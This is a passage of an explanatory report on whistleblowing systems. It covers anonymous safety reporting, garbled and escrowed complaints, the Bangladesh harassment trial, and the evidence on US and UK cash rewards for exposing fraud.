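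Boeing had promoted the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening, The Air Current reported. Boeing also produced no "quantifiable measures" of whether its safety initiatives worked, so the panel concluded that the company wasn't monitoring them.

Reports through Speak Up, Boeing's confidential and anonymous channel, rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, according to the company's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). By 2025 they had nearly quadrupled from the 2023 level, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. Trust may well have grown, but there are other possible explanations. A panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, which gave staff more reason to report and to expect that someone would listen. Boeing also changed the reporting tool.

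In a spring 2025 survey, Boeing employees said they did not trust senior leadership, and only 27% would highly recommend the company as a place to work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after 'brutal' employee feedback*. A later survey found that 79% were proud to work there, up 12 percentage points, according to Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026). Employees can be proud of Boeing and still expect reporting a safety problem to hurt their pay, which was the panel's concern.

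### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

Officials have measured how many people report, how safe hospital staff say they feel and how many nuclear allegations are substantiated. They believe the reports prevent accidents and harm to patients. This is plausible, but the evidence here comes from individual cases such as the Sterile Cockpit Rule. The design of each scheme is therefore the best guide to where else it might work.

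The aviation model suits mistakes that are frequent, small and mostly unintended. If 200 pilots report misreading the same chart, analysts can spot the problem without knowing who they were, and someone can redraw the chart without first establishing blame.

NASA's reporting system is much less suited to exposing deliberate concealment. Suppose an airline manager tells a mechanic to sign for an inspection that nobody carried out. If the mechanic signs, the violation is deliberate and the waiver doesn't cover it. If NASA staff decide that the report describes a crime, they will send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the mechanic's name on it. Otherwise, they will delete the manager's name, and the FAA won't be able to use the report to punish anyone. A mechanic who wants the manager stopped would do better to tell the FAA directly, but would then need protection from the airline.

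The NRC's approach suits such a case better because the agency can investigate a named manager and penalise the company. Its inspectors can also find managers who discourage reports, as they did at Saint Lucie. But workers usually have to give the NRC their names, and the agency has been slow to handle retaliation complaints, so they have little assurance of protection if their employer finds out they reported.

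Removing names also protects reporters better across a whole industry than in a small company. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands. The NRC, by contrast, withholds even the number of allegations for most organisations that use radioactive material but don't run reactors, because so few people work at each.

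## Can a reporter stay hidden when few people know the facts?

At a small workplace, even the number of reports can help identify a reporter, and the text of a report reveals much more. The group of people who could have written a given report is its anonymity set. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees receives an unsigned report about a pressure test on a pump. The author probably works in engineering, which has 150 people. The report gives the test result, which only 12 of them saw, and repeats a remark that the head of the team made to three colleagues. The anonymity set has shrunk from 2,000 to three, although nobody broke into the hotline or leaked a name. If one of the three argued about the test at the time, the team head will suspect that person first. He could also punish all three without knowing which of them wrote the report.

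An engineer could protect herself by leaving out the result and the remark, but then an investigator would have little to go on.

Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that the response to a report can also expose the person who made it. If an outside auditor turns up soon after an employee writes to them, the company may suspect a report even though it never sees one. Richter and Kusner are particularly concerned about companies developing advanced AI, where only a handful of specialists may know of a danger. They propose that auditors choose whom to audit partly at random, so that a company can't be sure a report prompted the visit.

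The number δ measures a reporter's protection. It is the most that one report may change the probability of any pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1 and a company initially thinks it equally likely that someone did or didn't report, then after watching the audits it can guess correctly whether someone reported at most 55% of the time.

This protection severely limits the effect of a single report, which can then raise the chance of an audit by no more than 10 percentage points. Richter and Kusner prove that one simple scheme, in which the auditor sometimes picks a company at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports, barely improves on chance. With ten companies and the same δ, it would pick the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for purely random audits. Adding noise to a running count of reports did much better in their simulations, but it works best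 when one company has many more reports than the next, so it would do little for an engineer who is the only person willing to report the pump.

### Garbled reporting

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a manager who threatens to punish staff if head office ever intervenes. If head office intervenes after every report and at no other time, the manager can infer from any intervention that somebody reported. Staff who believe the threat stay silent, so the manager never has to carry it out, and head office may conclude from the silence that nothing is wrong. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, concludes that an authority that responds too readily to reports can stop people from making them.

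One remedy is to make head office's response less predictable by sometimes intervening without a report. The manager then learns less from each intervention about whether anyone reported him. If he still punishes someone every time, he will often punish workers who kept quiet, which makes silence less safe.

Garbled reporting applies this idea to the records themselves, by adding known random noise so that no single record proves its author reported. Suppose a company asks all its staff whether their manager has harassed them. Its software records every yes accurately but also changes 20% of the noes to yes. If 2% of staff truly answer yes, the share of records showing a report is

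0.02 + (0.98 × 0.20) = 0.216

The chance that any one of these reports is genuine is 0.02 / 0.216, or about 9%. A manager who obtained the file and punished everyone listed as a reporter would punish about ten silent people for each real one. Yet the company can still work out the true rate:

(0.216 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.02

The calculation subtracts 0.20 because a fifth of the records would show a report even if nobody had made one. It then divides by 0.80 because a worker who answers yes would have had a 20% chance of being recorded as a reporter even if they had answered no.

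This calculation is reliable only for large groups, because the number of true reports grows in proportion to the workforce, while the standard error of the estimate grows only with the workforce's square root. Among 200 staff there would be four true reports and a standard error of about seven, so the company couldn't distinguish four reports from none. Among 10,000 staff there would be 200 true reports and a standard error of about 50, so the company could tell that a problem exists.

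A company can reduce the noise by fixing the number of planted reports instead of leaving it to chance. With exactly 40 planted reports among the 200 staff, the standard error would fall from seven to about one. But this gives workers less protection if the records leak. If a manager knows that the software planted exactly two reports in a team of ten and he sees three, he can tell that at least one is genuine. To him, each of the three people would have about a one in three chance of having made a genuine report.

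Garbling also limits what the company can do with a report. It can't fairly dismiss a manager over a record that has a 9% chance of being genuine, though it might send him on a training course. The method suits yes-or-no questions much better than detailed allegations, because software can't invent a convincing account of a falsified pump test to help hide a real one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting people to complain first and then increasing enforcement, while keeping constant how much each intervention reveals.

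In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, the person answering adds the noise. A worker might privately roll a die, say yes on a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker can say no whatever the die shows, and researchers have found that many people do. Once enough people do this, a yes becomes incriminating again. When software adds the noise, a manager can't prevent that by frightening staff, but the staff have to trust that the software works as promised.

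### The Bangladesh experiment

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers from a local university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About four in five of the workers were women, and more than nine in ten managers were men.

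The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer directly or to have their answers garbled. For the garbled group, the software set two in every ten records to yes in advance, whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this before asking about harassment.

| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported when asked directly | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Increase with garbling, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
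| Increase relative to direct questions | 45% | 290% | 271% |

Garbling raised reporting of each type of harassment by a similar number of percentage points, but the relative increase was much larger for physical and sexual harassment because few workers had reported these when asked directly. An estimated 7.7% of all workers in the garbled group reported sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that the company would have learned of only about 1.9% through its existing channels.

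They also tested whether workers would report more if interviewers didn't ask for their team or supervisor's name, or if interviewers first chatted with them about family and hobbies. Neither step significantly increased reporting. Not being asked for a supervisor's name may have done little to reassure workers, because the interviewer had just called them on a number their employer had supplied.

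The garbling script also included an assurance that reporting was safe, which could have encouraged workers even if they ignored the noise. To test this, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say yes, so the script doesn't seem to have made them more trusting in general. Confusion about the method doesn't explain the results either. About 9% of the garbled group got at least one question about it wrong, but counting all of those workers' harassment answers as no still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points.

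This is good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to answer, at least in a survey, but it doesn't show that every additional report was true. Boudreau and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that nobody made a false accusation. They also gave senior managers only combined results. A permanent system that led to investigations would give supervisors more reason to retaliate and workers more reason to lie.

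### Information escrows

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes how an escrow could handle complaints of harassment. An employee writes a complaint about a named manager and gives it to an independent agent, who keeps it sealed. If a second employee deposits a complaint about the same manager, the agent forwards both to the authorities. Until then, the first employee can still report openly on her own.

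The first person to accuse someone takes the greatest risk. It is her word against his, he can attack her credibility, and she can't know whether anyone will support her. She may also be unsure whether what happened was serious enough to report until she learns that it happened to others. With an escrow, she still doesn't know whether she is the first to complain, but she knows that the agent will forward her complaint only if someone else has also complained about him.

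Investigators can benefit too. Because the complaints are sealed, the second person can't copy the first complaint, so similar details in both are stronger evidence. Each complaint may also have been written soon after the event, when the memory was fresh.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow might affect investigations of professors who harass students. They guessed the inputs from informal conversations with professors and students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow and that 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent would use one. The average chance that a harasser would face investigation rose from 27% to 31%, but about three-quarters of the sealed complaints were never matched with another. When the agent had to wait for three complaints instead of two, 97% stayed sealed. If 70% of victims would have complained openly without an escrow,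 adding one slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some of these victims used it instead of complaining openly.

Callisto, an American non-profit founded in 2011, runs an escrow for students who have been sexually assaulted. Universities originally hosted it and received a sealed report only when another student named the same person. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), who write approvingly of the system, say it was hard to expand because universities put their reputations first. In October 2023 Callisto opened it to anyone with a US university email address, without needing the university's agreement. A student now enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a social media handle. If two entries match, a counsellor contacts each student separately to explain the options, and the students decide whether to act.

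Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025) reports that students at 477 campuses had opened accounts by spring 2025, and its *Our Impact* says some matches have involved three or more survivors. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* says that people who used the university version were six times more likely to report an assault, but students who sought out a reporting tool may already have been more willing to report. The number of accounts also can't show how often sealed complaints match, or how often a match leads to action against the attacker.

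Employers may be as reluctant as universities were. An American employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it dealt with complaints promptly, but it can't act on a complaint that an agent keeps sealed.

### When the second report never comes

An escrow is least likely to help when few people know the facts. Suppose each witness has an independent 15% chance of depositing a complaint. With 30 witnesses, the chance that at least two will do so is 95%. With only three, as in the pump example, it is 6%. Even if two of the three do come forward, neither is complaining alone, but the escrow doesn't hide them from the team head.

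Boudreau and colleagues argue from their Bangladesh data that many victims of harassment would never be joined by a second complainant. They estimate that only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second. The figures were 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. But these estimates probably exaggerate how isolated victims were, because they rely on about seven workers per team, while the teams averaged about 53. If 7.7% of a team that size had been sexually harassed, there would be about four victims, most of whom the researchers would not have interviewed. Even so, a rule requiring two complainants would leave some victims with no remedy.

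Waiting for a match can also let the harm continue, and the second report of a safety concern might arrive only after the accident. Delay is unfair to innocent people too, since someone accused years later may struggle to reconstruct an alibi while the accuser has a detailed account from the time. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear an accusation deposit their own version of events.

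Two people with a grudge could also agree to deposit matching lies, and this collusion may be harder to detect when complaints are sealed than when they are open. Investigators can be more confident in matching complaints if the accusers worked at the organisation at different times and never met, but members of a small team nearly always know each other.

A guilty manager might file a complaint about himself to find out whether anyone else has. Attackers often do something similar at Callisto by entering their own social media handles, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger. This is partly why Callisto has a counsellor check each report before it puts people in touch with each other.

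Investigators might also start to dismiss any complaint that arrives alone, reasoning that a serious complaint would have found a match. Relying on the number of accusers can cause problems even without an escrow. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a system that combines several accusations to judge whether someone committed at least one offence. They find that when conviction brings a severe punishment, witness reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and offences remain common. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to treat two accusations as proof.

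### Following up with anonymous reporters

An investigator who doesn't know who wrote a report can't interview the author, judge how they came to know the facts or arrange protection for them. Ayres and Unkovic note that a Yale University committee argued in 2010 against setting up an anonymous reporting website, saying that confidential reports from named people were more useful to both the university and the person complaining. Employers uphold anonymous hotline reports less often than named ones.

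Two-way anonymous messaging can recover some of what the investigator loses. The engineer can log in to a hotline with a code and answer questions about the pump without giving her name. She might say which folder contains the original test results. If the investigator finds them there, the case can rest on those results, and the engineer may never need to testify. The investigator can also tell her what the company did about the pump, which matters because many people stay silent because they believe nothing will happen.

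This works only if she logs in again, and her answers may reveal who she is. Suppose 32 people could have written the report, and each answer rules out half of those who remain. After five answers, only she is left. An investigator can narrow the list more slowly by asking where to find records rather than what she saw or who was in the room. The investigator can also collect records for several other products along with the pump's, so that the team head can't tell from the request which test somebody reported.

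## Do government cash rewards uncover more wrongdoing?

A government can pay people enough to make reporting worth the risk when anonymity does little to protect them. The United States has done this far more than any other country, chiefly for fraud against the government, securities fraud and tax evasion. Its rewards probably expose and deter more financial fraud, though researchers have struggled to separate the effect of the money from that of other changes at the same time.

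### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, such as a hospital that bills for treatment it never gave. Under the Act's qui tam rule, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the suit recovers.

Suppose a billing clerk discovers that her hospital has overcharged the government by $10 million. She files a suit, which the court seals for at least 60 days so that the government can investigate before the hospital knows. According to Judge Don Willett's federal appeals court opinion in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026), the Justice Department may then take over the case, and if it declines, the clerk can continue alone. A hospital that loses must pay up to three times the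 government's loss, here $30 million, plus civil penalties.

The clerk would get 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joined her case and 25% to 30% if it didn't (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021, *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*). On $30 million, that is $4.5 million to $7.5 million with the government's help, or $7.5 million to $9 million without it. Her share comes out of what the hospital pays, so she gets nothing if the case fails. She also has to go to court, so the Act can't guarantee her anonymity.

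The government can still end a suit that it chose not to join. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and she sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government at first stayed out, but later asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be costly to litigate. The trial judge agreed, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. So although people don't need an official's permission to start a qui tam case, they can rarely finish one if the government objects.

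Some judges doubt that Congress can let private citizens bring qui tam suits, which are filed on the government's behalf. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a trial judge in Florida, became the first federal judge to declare them unconstitutional. The case was brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who accused her employer of defrauding Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Mizelle held that Zafirov was acting as a federal officer without a proper appointment. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, unanimously overturned the ruling. It reasoned that a person who brings a qui tam suit isn't an officer because the role is temporary and ends with the case (National Law Review, *The Battle Continues*, 2026).

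The trial court must now decide whether qui tam violates two other parts of the Constitution, which give the president executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A second appeals court, the Third Circuit, is considering similar arguments, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* (2026). The judgment at stake there is the largest ever in a False Claims Act case that the government declined to join.

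Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act* (2026) reports that five appeals courts have rejected challenges to qui tam suits, but three Supreme Court justices have voiced doubts about them. Judge Willett also expressed doubts in a separate opinion in the Jackson case, according to the blog post *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (A Plebe's Site, 2026). Qui tam suits remain lawful for now, and even if the Supreme Court ended them, the SEC could probably keep paying whistleblowers because its own officials, rather than the whistleblowers, bring the cases.

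### Selling information to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC must pay the 10% to 30% share to a whistleblower who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case above the $1 million threshold. People don't qualify if they wait until investigators question them, or if they repeat public information without adding analysis of their own.

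Within that range, the SEC has some discretion. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, it normally pays the full 30%, provided the whistleblower helped investigators and did nothing wrong. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it cut four awards that year for taking part and eight for delay. The penalty for delay matters because a fraud usually grows with time, and so does the fine the whistleblower hopes to share.

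The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs a third large programme, which is more lenient towards accomplices. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker, received $104 million even though he had gone to prison for his part in the tax evasion he reported.

| | False Claims Act | SEC | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Justice Department or the whistleblower | SEC | IRS |
| Minimum size | None | Over $1 million in sanctions | Over $2 million in dispute |
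| Whistleblower's share | 15–30% | 10–30% | 15–30% |
| Secrecy | No guarantee | Can stay anonymous, through a lawyer, until payment | Agency protects identity as far as the law allows |

SEC awards come from the Investor Protection Fund, which consists of penalties that lawbreakers have paid, plus interest, so taxpayers don't finance them. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. Whistleblowers depend on the SEC to collect the money they are awarded. One person who won an award in September 2025 received nothing because the SEC hadn't yet collected any money.

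Even successful whistleblowers often wait several years for their award (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, 2019). The SEC must first investigate, bring a case and win it. It then posts a public notice, and anyone who thinks they contributed has 90 days to apply. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, point out that the SEC posts these notices even for cases that no whistleblower started. Staff must review every application, so hopeless claims can delay good ones. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded.

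The odds across all tipsters are much worse. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the programme received more than 52,000 tips in its first ten years and paid $1.1 billion to 214 people. That is one award for about every 240 tips, and about $21,000 per tip. The average award was around $5 million. The manager in the earlier example, who faced an expected loss of $100,000 from retaliation, would need about a 2% chance of an award that size to break even. Someone with documents from inside a large fraud might well have that chance, but the average tipster's chance was about 0.4%.

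| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 25,000 | 27,000 | 26,000 |
| People granted awards | 47 | 48 | 65 |
| Total awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |
| SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |

The 2026 figures come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Tip counts are a poor measure of how many people come forward, because the same two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the totals would be roughly 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025.

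Awards rose in 2026 while enforcement fell, probably because the awards came from cases that began years earlier. There may be less money for future whistleblowers. The SEC obtained orders for payments of $1.095 billion in 2026, the lowest total since at least 2018, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). Even if the SEC collected all of it and whistleblowers had prompted every case, awards at the maximum rate would total only about $330 million.

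### Who exposes fraud

The best-known evidence for rewards comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They compared health care with other industries. Health care employees can often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere, as Spagnolo and Nyreröd report. The sample was small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

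Those employees took a serious risk. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer writing in ProMarket, quotes the researchers' finding that in 82% of cases the whistleblower lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. False bills leave a record that a nurse or clerk can check against the treatment a patient received, whereas an employee at a software company may never see the accounts that its executives falsify. Rewards may also change who reports a fraud first without exposing any more frauds. Suppose that without rewards, employees would expose 14 frauds in health care and other people would expose 86. If rewards led employees to expose 46 more that would otherwise have stayed hidden, their share would rise to 41%. But it would also rise to 41% if employees instead reported 27 of the frauds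 that auditors, journalists and others would have exposed anyway. Dyck and his colleagues couldn't count the frauds that nobody discovered, so the percentages can't show which of these happened.

Andrew Call and colleagues studied enforcement actions over misleading financial reports. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger fines for companies and longer prison terms for guilty executives. This fits the idea that insiders provide evidence investigators would otherwise struggle to find. But employees may be more willing to report flagrant frauds, which would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower. The study also compared cases with and without a whistleblower, not with and without a reward, so it is better evidence of the value of inside information than of the need to pay for it.

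Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of money, because experimenters decide who is offered a reward. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe an experiment on tax evasion in which rewards increased reporting, and larger rewards increased it more. But participants don't risk their careers, so a government can't use these experiments to work out how much it would need to pay.

### Do rewards deter fraud?

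Executives may decide not to commit fraud if they expect someone to report them. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the Dodd-Frank rewards had this effect. Before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, seventeen states already had laws that rewarded people for exposing securities fraud at companies in which state pension funds had invested. Other companies first faced whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank. If rewards deter fraud, fraud should have fallen more at these companies once the federal programme began.

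Berger and Lee compared the financial reports of more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. According to Chicago Booth, they estimated that Dodd-Frank reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the method. These reductions are relative, so a company with a 10% chance of committing fraud would now have a roughly 8% to 9% chance.

This is a better test than simply comparing the years before and after 2010, because the financial crisis and the rest of Dodd-Frank also affected companies in that period. But Berger and Lee used the F-score, a formula that estimates the risk of misstated accounts from figures such as a company's performance and outside financing, rather than observing fraud directly. The score could fall because executives who feared a whistleblower cleaned up their accounts, or because they became better at making false accounts look normal. The companies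 that pension funds choose to invest in may also have recovered from the crisis differently from the rest.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite a 2019 draft by Berger and Lee, which found that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by only 5% to 9%. They also cite a study by Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu, which found that a different sign of aggressive accounting fell by about 11% after Dodd-Frank. Both teams inferred misconduct from company accounts, so their results are less independent than they look.

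Jetson Leder-Luis used a more direct measure, Medicare's payments. He examined four large whistleblower cases that ended in settlements, using claims from 1999 to 2016. For each type of treatment involved, he built a comparison, called a synthetic control, from similar treatments that no whistleblower had challenged. He weighted these so that their combined past spending matched the path of spending on the challenged treatment. If spending on the challenged treatment then fell below the comparison, he attributed the gap to the case.

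Nyreröd and Spagnolo report that in the 2020 version of his paper, these gaps totalled more than $18 billion over the first five years and averaged 6.7 times the settlement. They call the study one of the most rigorous on the subject. The main threat to its findings is that something else may have changed at the same time, such as the arrival of a new treatment or a Medicare payment rule that affected only the challenged treatment. Hospitals might also have moved their false claims to a different billing code, in which case Medicare would have saved less than it appeared to. These were large cases that ended in settlements, so the multiple of 6.7 shouldn't be applied to the many suits that fail.

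Israel's experience suggests that publicity can matter more than the payments. In 2013 the country opened a tax hotline, offered rewards and ran a large media campaign. The hotline recovered very little and the tax authority paid only two rewards that year, but tax collections rose significantly in industries where evasion was common. The researchers attributed this to deterrence. But the three measures began together, so nobody can tell how much the rewards contributed.

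### The frauds that insiders can see

Jochnowitz and colleagues worry that rewards steer the SEC towards misconduct that is easy to detect. They used AI to extract details from more than 5,000 documents on about 3,149 enforcement actions between 2011 and 2025. Cases involving poor or false company records accounted for $33.3 billion in sanctions, about 60% of the total. Market manipulation accounted for about $6 billion and insider trading for $666 million.

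An employee can copy a false ledger but rarely sees the trades at several firms that together manipulate a share price. Jochnowitz and colleagues suggest that insiders' tips make the SEC better at pursuing record-keeping cases, so these cases take fewer resources and the SEC pursues more of them.

Their data can't confirm this, as they acknowledge. The SEC doesn't disclose which cases began with a tip, and the data start in the year the programme opened, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The data also exclude cases with sanctions of $1 million or less, many of them against individuals. About $5.8 billion of the sanctions came from a campaign against bankers who did business on private messaging apps, and the SEC usually found those cases through its own inspections.

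According to the SEC, manipulation was the most common subject of tips in 2025, at 28%, compared with 11% for company disclosures and accounts. Whistleblowers choose these labels themselves, and a few people who send many tips may distort the shares. Still, people do seem to report market manipulation, and the SEC may find those tips harder to turn into cases. Rewards could well be strengthening an existing bias towards wrongdoing that leaves a paper trail, but Jochnowitz and colleagues have shown only that the bias exists.

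### Britain's change of mind

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, advised Parliament against rewards. They had looked at the American programmes and found no empirical evidence that paying people increased the number or quality of reports. They also expected a reward scheme to be costly to run and to benefit very few whistleblowers.

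The objection about evidence was too strong even when it was made, because Dyck and his colleagues had published their study in 2010. Later research on Dodd-Frank and Medicare has weakened it further. The point that few people benefit still stands, as the SEC's award figures show.

Spagnolo and Nyreröd roughly compared the costs and returns of the SEC's whistleblower programme. By 2018, whistleblowers had helped the SEC obtain $1.7 billion in sanctions, or about $60,000 for each tip it had received. Even on generous assumptions about pay, its whistleblower office had cost about $2,300 per tip. That figure greatly understates the programme's cost because it leaves out the awards and the investigators and lawyers who turned tips into cases. But the gap is large enough that the programme probably still paid for itself, unless the SEC would have won nearly all of those sanctions anyway.

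British officials have since become more supportive of rewards. In December 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a research institute in London, concluded that rewards can help detect and deter financial crime. It recommended a pilot designed for British institutions, with protection against retaliation and a regulator strong enough to act on reports. Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, said the report made "an unanswerable case". Freshfields' *Financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK* (2024) reports that even the FCA had begun to show some support.

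Ephgrave complained that British whistleblowers were taking their information to American agencies, which then collected the fines. The SEC's report for 2025 lists the United Kingdom among the five foreign countries from which it received the most tips. Britain already paid for some information about cartels and tax, but the sums were small. In 2019 its competition authority would pay at most £100,000 for exposing a cartel, which might not cover two years' lost salary for a senior manager. In November 2025 the tax authority moved much closer to the American model with a scheme that offers 15% to 30% of the tax recovered in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

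### What a share of the penalty requires

These rewards can work only if somebody broke a law, which leaves out many safety concerns. Legislators can narrow this gap by requiring companies to disclose test results or accidents, since hiding them then becomes an offence. A whistleblower could earn a reward for exposing the concealment without proving that the design was unsafe. But this wouldn't help an engineer whose company disclosed everything and went ahead with the design anyway.

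The penalty also has to be large. Under the SEC's rules, a whistleblower gets nothing from a case with $900,000 in sanctions, but at least $110,000 from one with $1.1 million if the SEC collects it all. Rewards depend on the size of the fine rather than the harm. In the data that Jochnowitz and colleagues collected, the average recorded penalty in foreign bribery cases was about $89 million, enough for an award of up to $27 million. A dangerous shortcut at a small laboratory might threaten many more people but lead to a fine of a few thousand dollars, or none if someone reports it before anything goes wrong.

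Finally, whistleblowers need an agency that is able and willing to investigate. The SEC lost 17% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), and brought fewer than half as many enforcement actions in 2026 as in 2023. The promise of a 30% reward is worth less if the agency is less likely to bring a case.

A percentage of a fine is worth little to an insider if the regulator pursues a company's critics instead, as happened with the German payments firm Wirecard. Critics accused Wirecard of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. Each time, the company blamed market manipulation, and the German regulator investigated the accusers. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that it couldn't find $2 billion, and its shares fell from €104 to less than €2 in nine days. Qui tam partly solves the problem of a regulator that won't act, because a whistleblower can sue without waiting for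 an agency, but the False Claims Act covers only frauds on the government.

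## Can rewards backfire, and should employers pay for reports?

The British regulators who advised against rewards in 2014 also expected payment to do harm. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024) lists their fears, including poor-quality reports, damage to companies' internal reporting systems and traders entrapping one another. Other critics argue that payment weakens the moral motive to report, or that it gives witnesses a reason to let a fraud grow. The evidence on large American awards is fairly reassuring. Small payments, the kind employers are most likely to offer, look riskier.

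### False claims

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three appeals court rulings made these suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. One allowed whistleblowers to win more than they had asked for in their original complaint. Dey and colleagues compared trial courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere, before and after the ruling. If money mainly attracts people with worthless claims, suits should have failed more often where rewards rose.

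Courts with higher rewards received about 7% more suits, although this estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level in most of the models. The Justice Department spent over a third longer investigating suits in those courts. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about three percentage points, from averages of roughly 18%.

The apparent rise in quality is less certain than the modest rise in the number of suits. One ruling stopped the Justice Department from vetoing settlements in suits it hadn't joined, which could produce more settlements without better claims. Also, at least a quarter of the observations are years in which a court received no suits, and the averages appear to count these as zero settlements and zero days of investigation. A court's averages could therefore rise because it received one suit instead of none, even if that suit was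 no better than usual. Still, the study gives no sign of a large increase in worthless suits.

Only about a quarter of whistleblower suits with available court records ended in a settlement, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. People who sue must at least prepare a case for court, whereas sending a tip to the SEC takes almost no effort, so a few people can send thousands. A company hotline that offered cash rewards would have the same problem.

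Payment can also weaken a true report, because the accused can point out that the witness stands to gain. For cartels, where several people usually know the facts, Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the first person to report and relying in court on testimony from a second, who gets leniency but no payment.

### Skipping the employer

Companies worry that employees hoping for an award will go straight to the government, leaving managers no chance to fix the problem. After rewards rose, Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of suits that began with an internal report. Overall, 54% of the employees who sued had told someone at the company first. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite higher figures, 83% for SEC whistleblowers and 90% for a group of 126 False Claims Act cases. Dey and colleagues' figure may be lower partly because they counted an internal report only if the court papers described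 one unambiguously.

These figures leave out everyone who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and never contacted the government. Higher rewards could have led some people to bypass their managers and encouraged others, whose managers had ignored them, to sue. The share that reported internally might then stay the same even though companies were hearing about fewer problems they could have fixed.

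Among the 897 employees who reported to their company first, 61% said it ignored them and only 6% said it opened an investigation. Companies that responded well would rarely have ended up in this sample. But in a draft of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Bypassing such a company may be sensible.

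The SEC tries to keep internal reporting attractive. People who tell their employer first can still qualify for an award, and the SEC can consider whether they used the company's own channel when it sets the amount. Cleary Gottlieb notes that a Justice Department pilot programme has a similar rule. In the department's scheme for antitrust offences, employees have 120 days after an internal report to bring the same information to the government, according to the firm's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. That gives the company time to act without the employee losing the chance of an award.

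The law on retaliation, by contrast, gives employees a reason to go to the SEC early, even if they don't care about the money. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who has told only her manager must rely on other laws, such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Money and conscience

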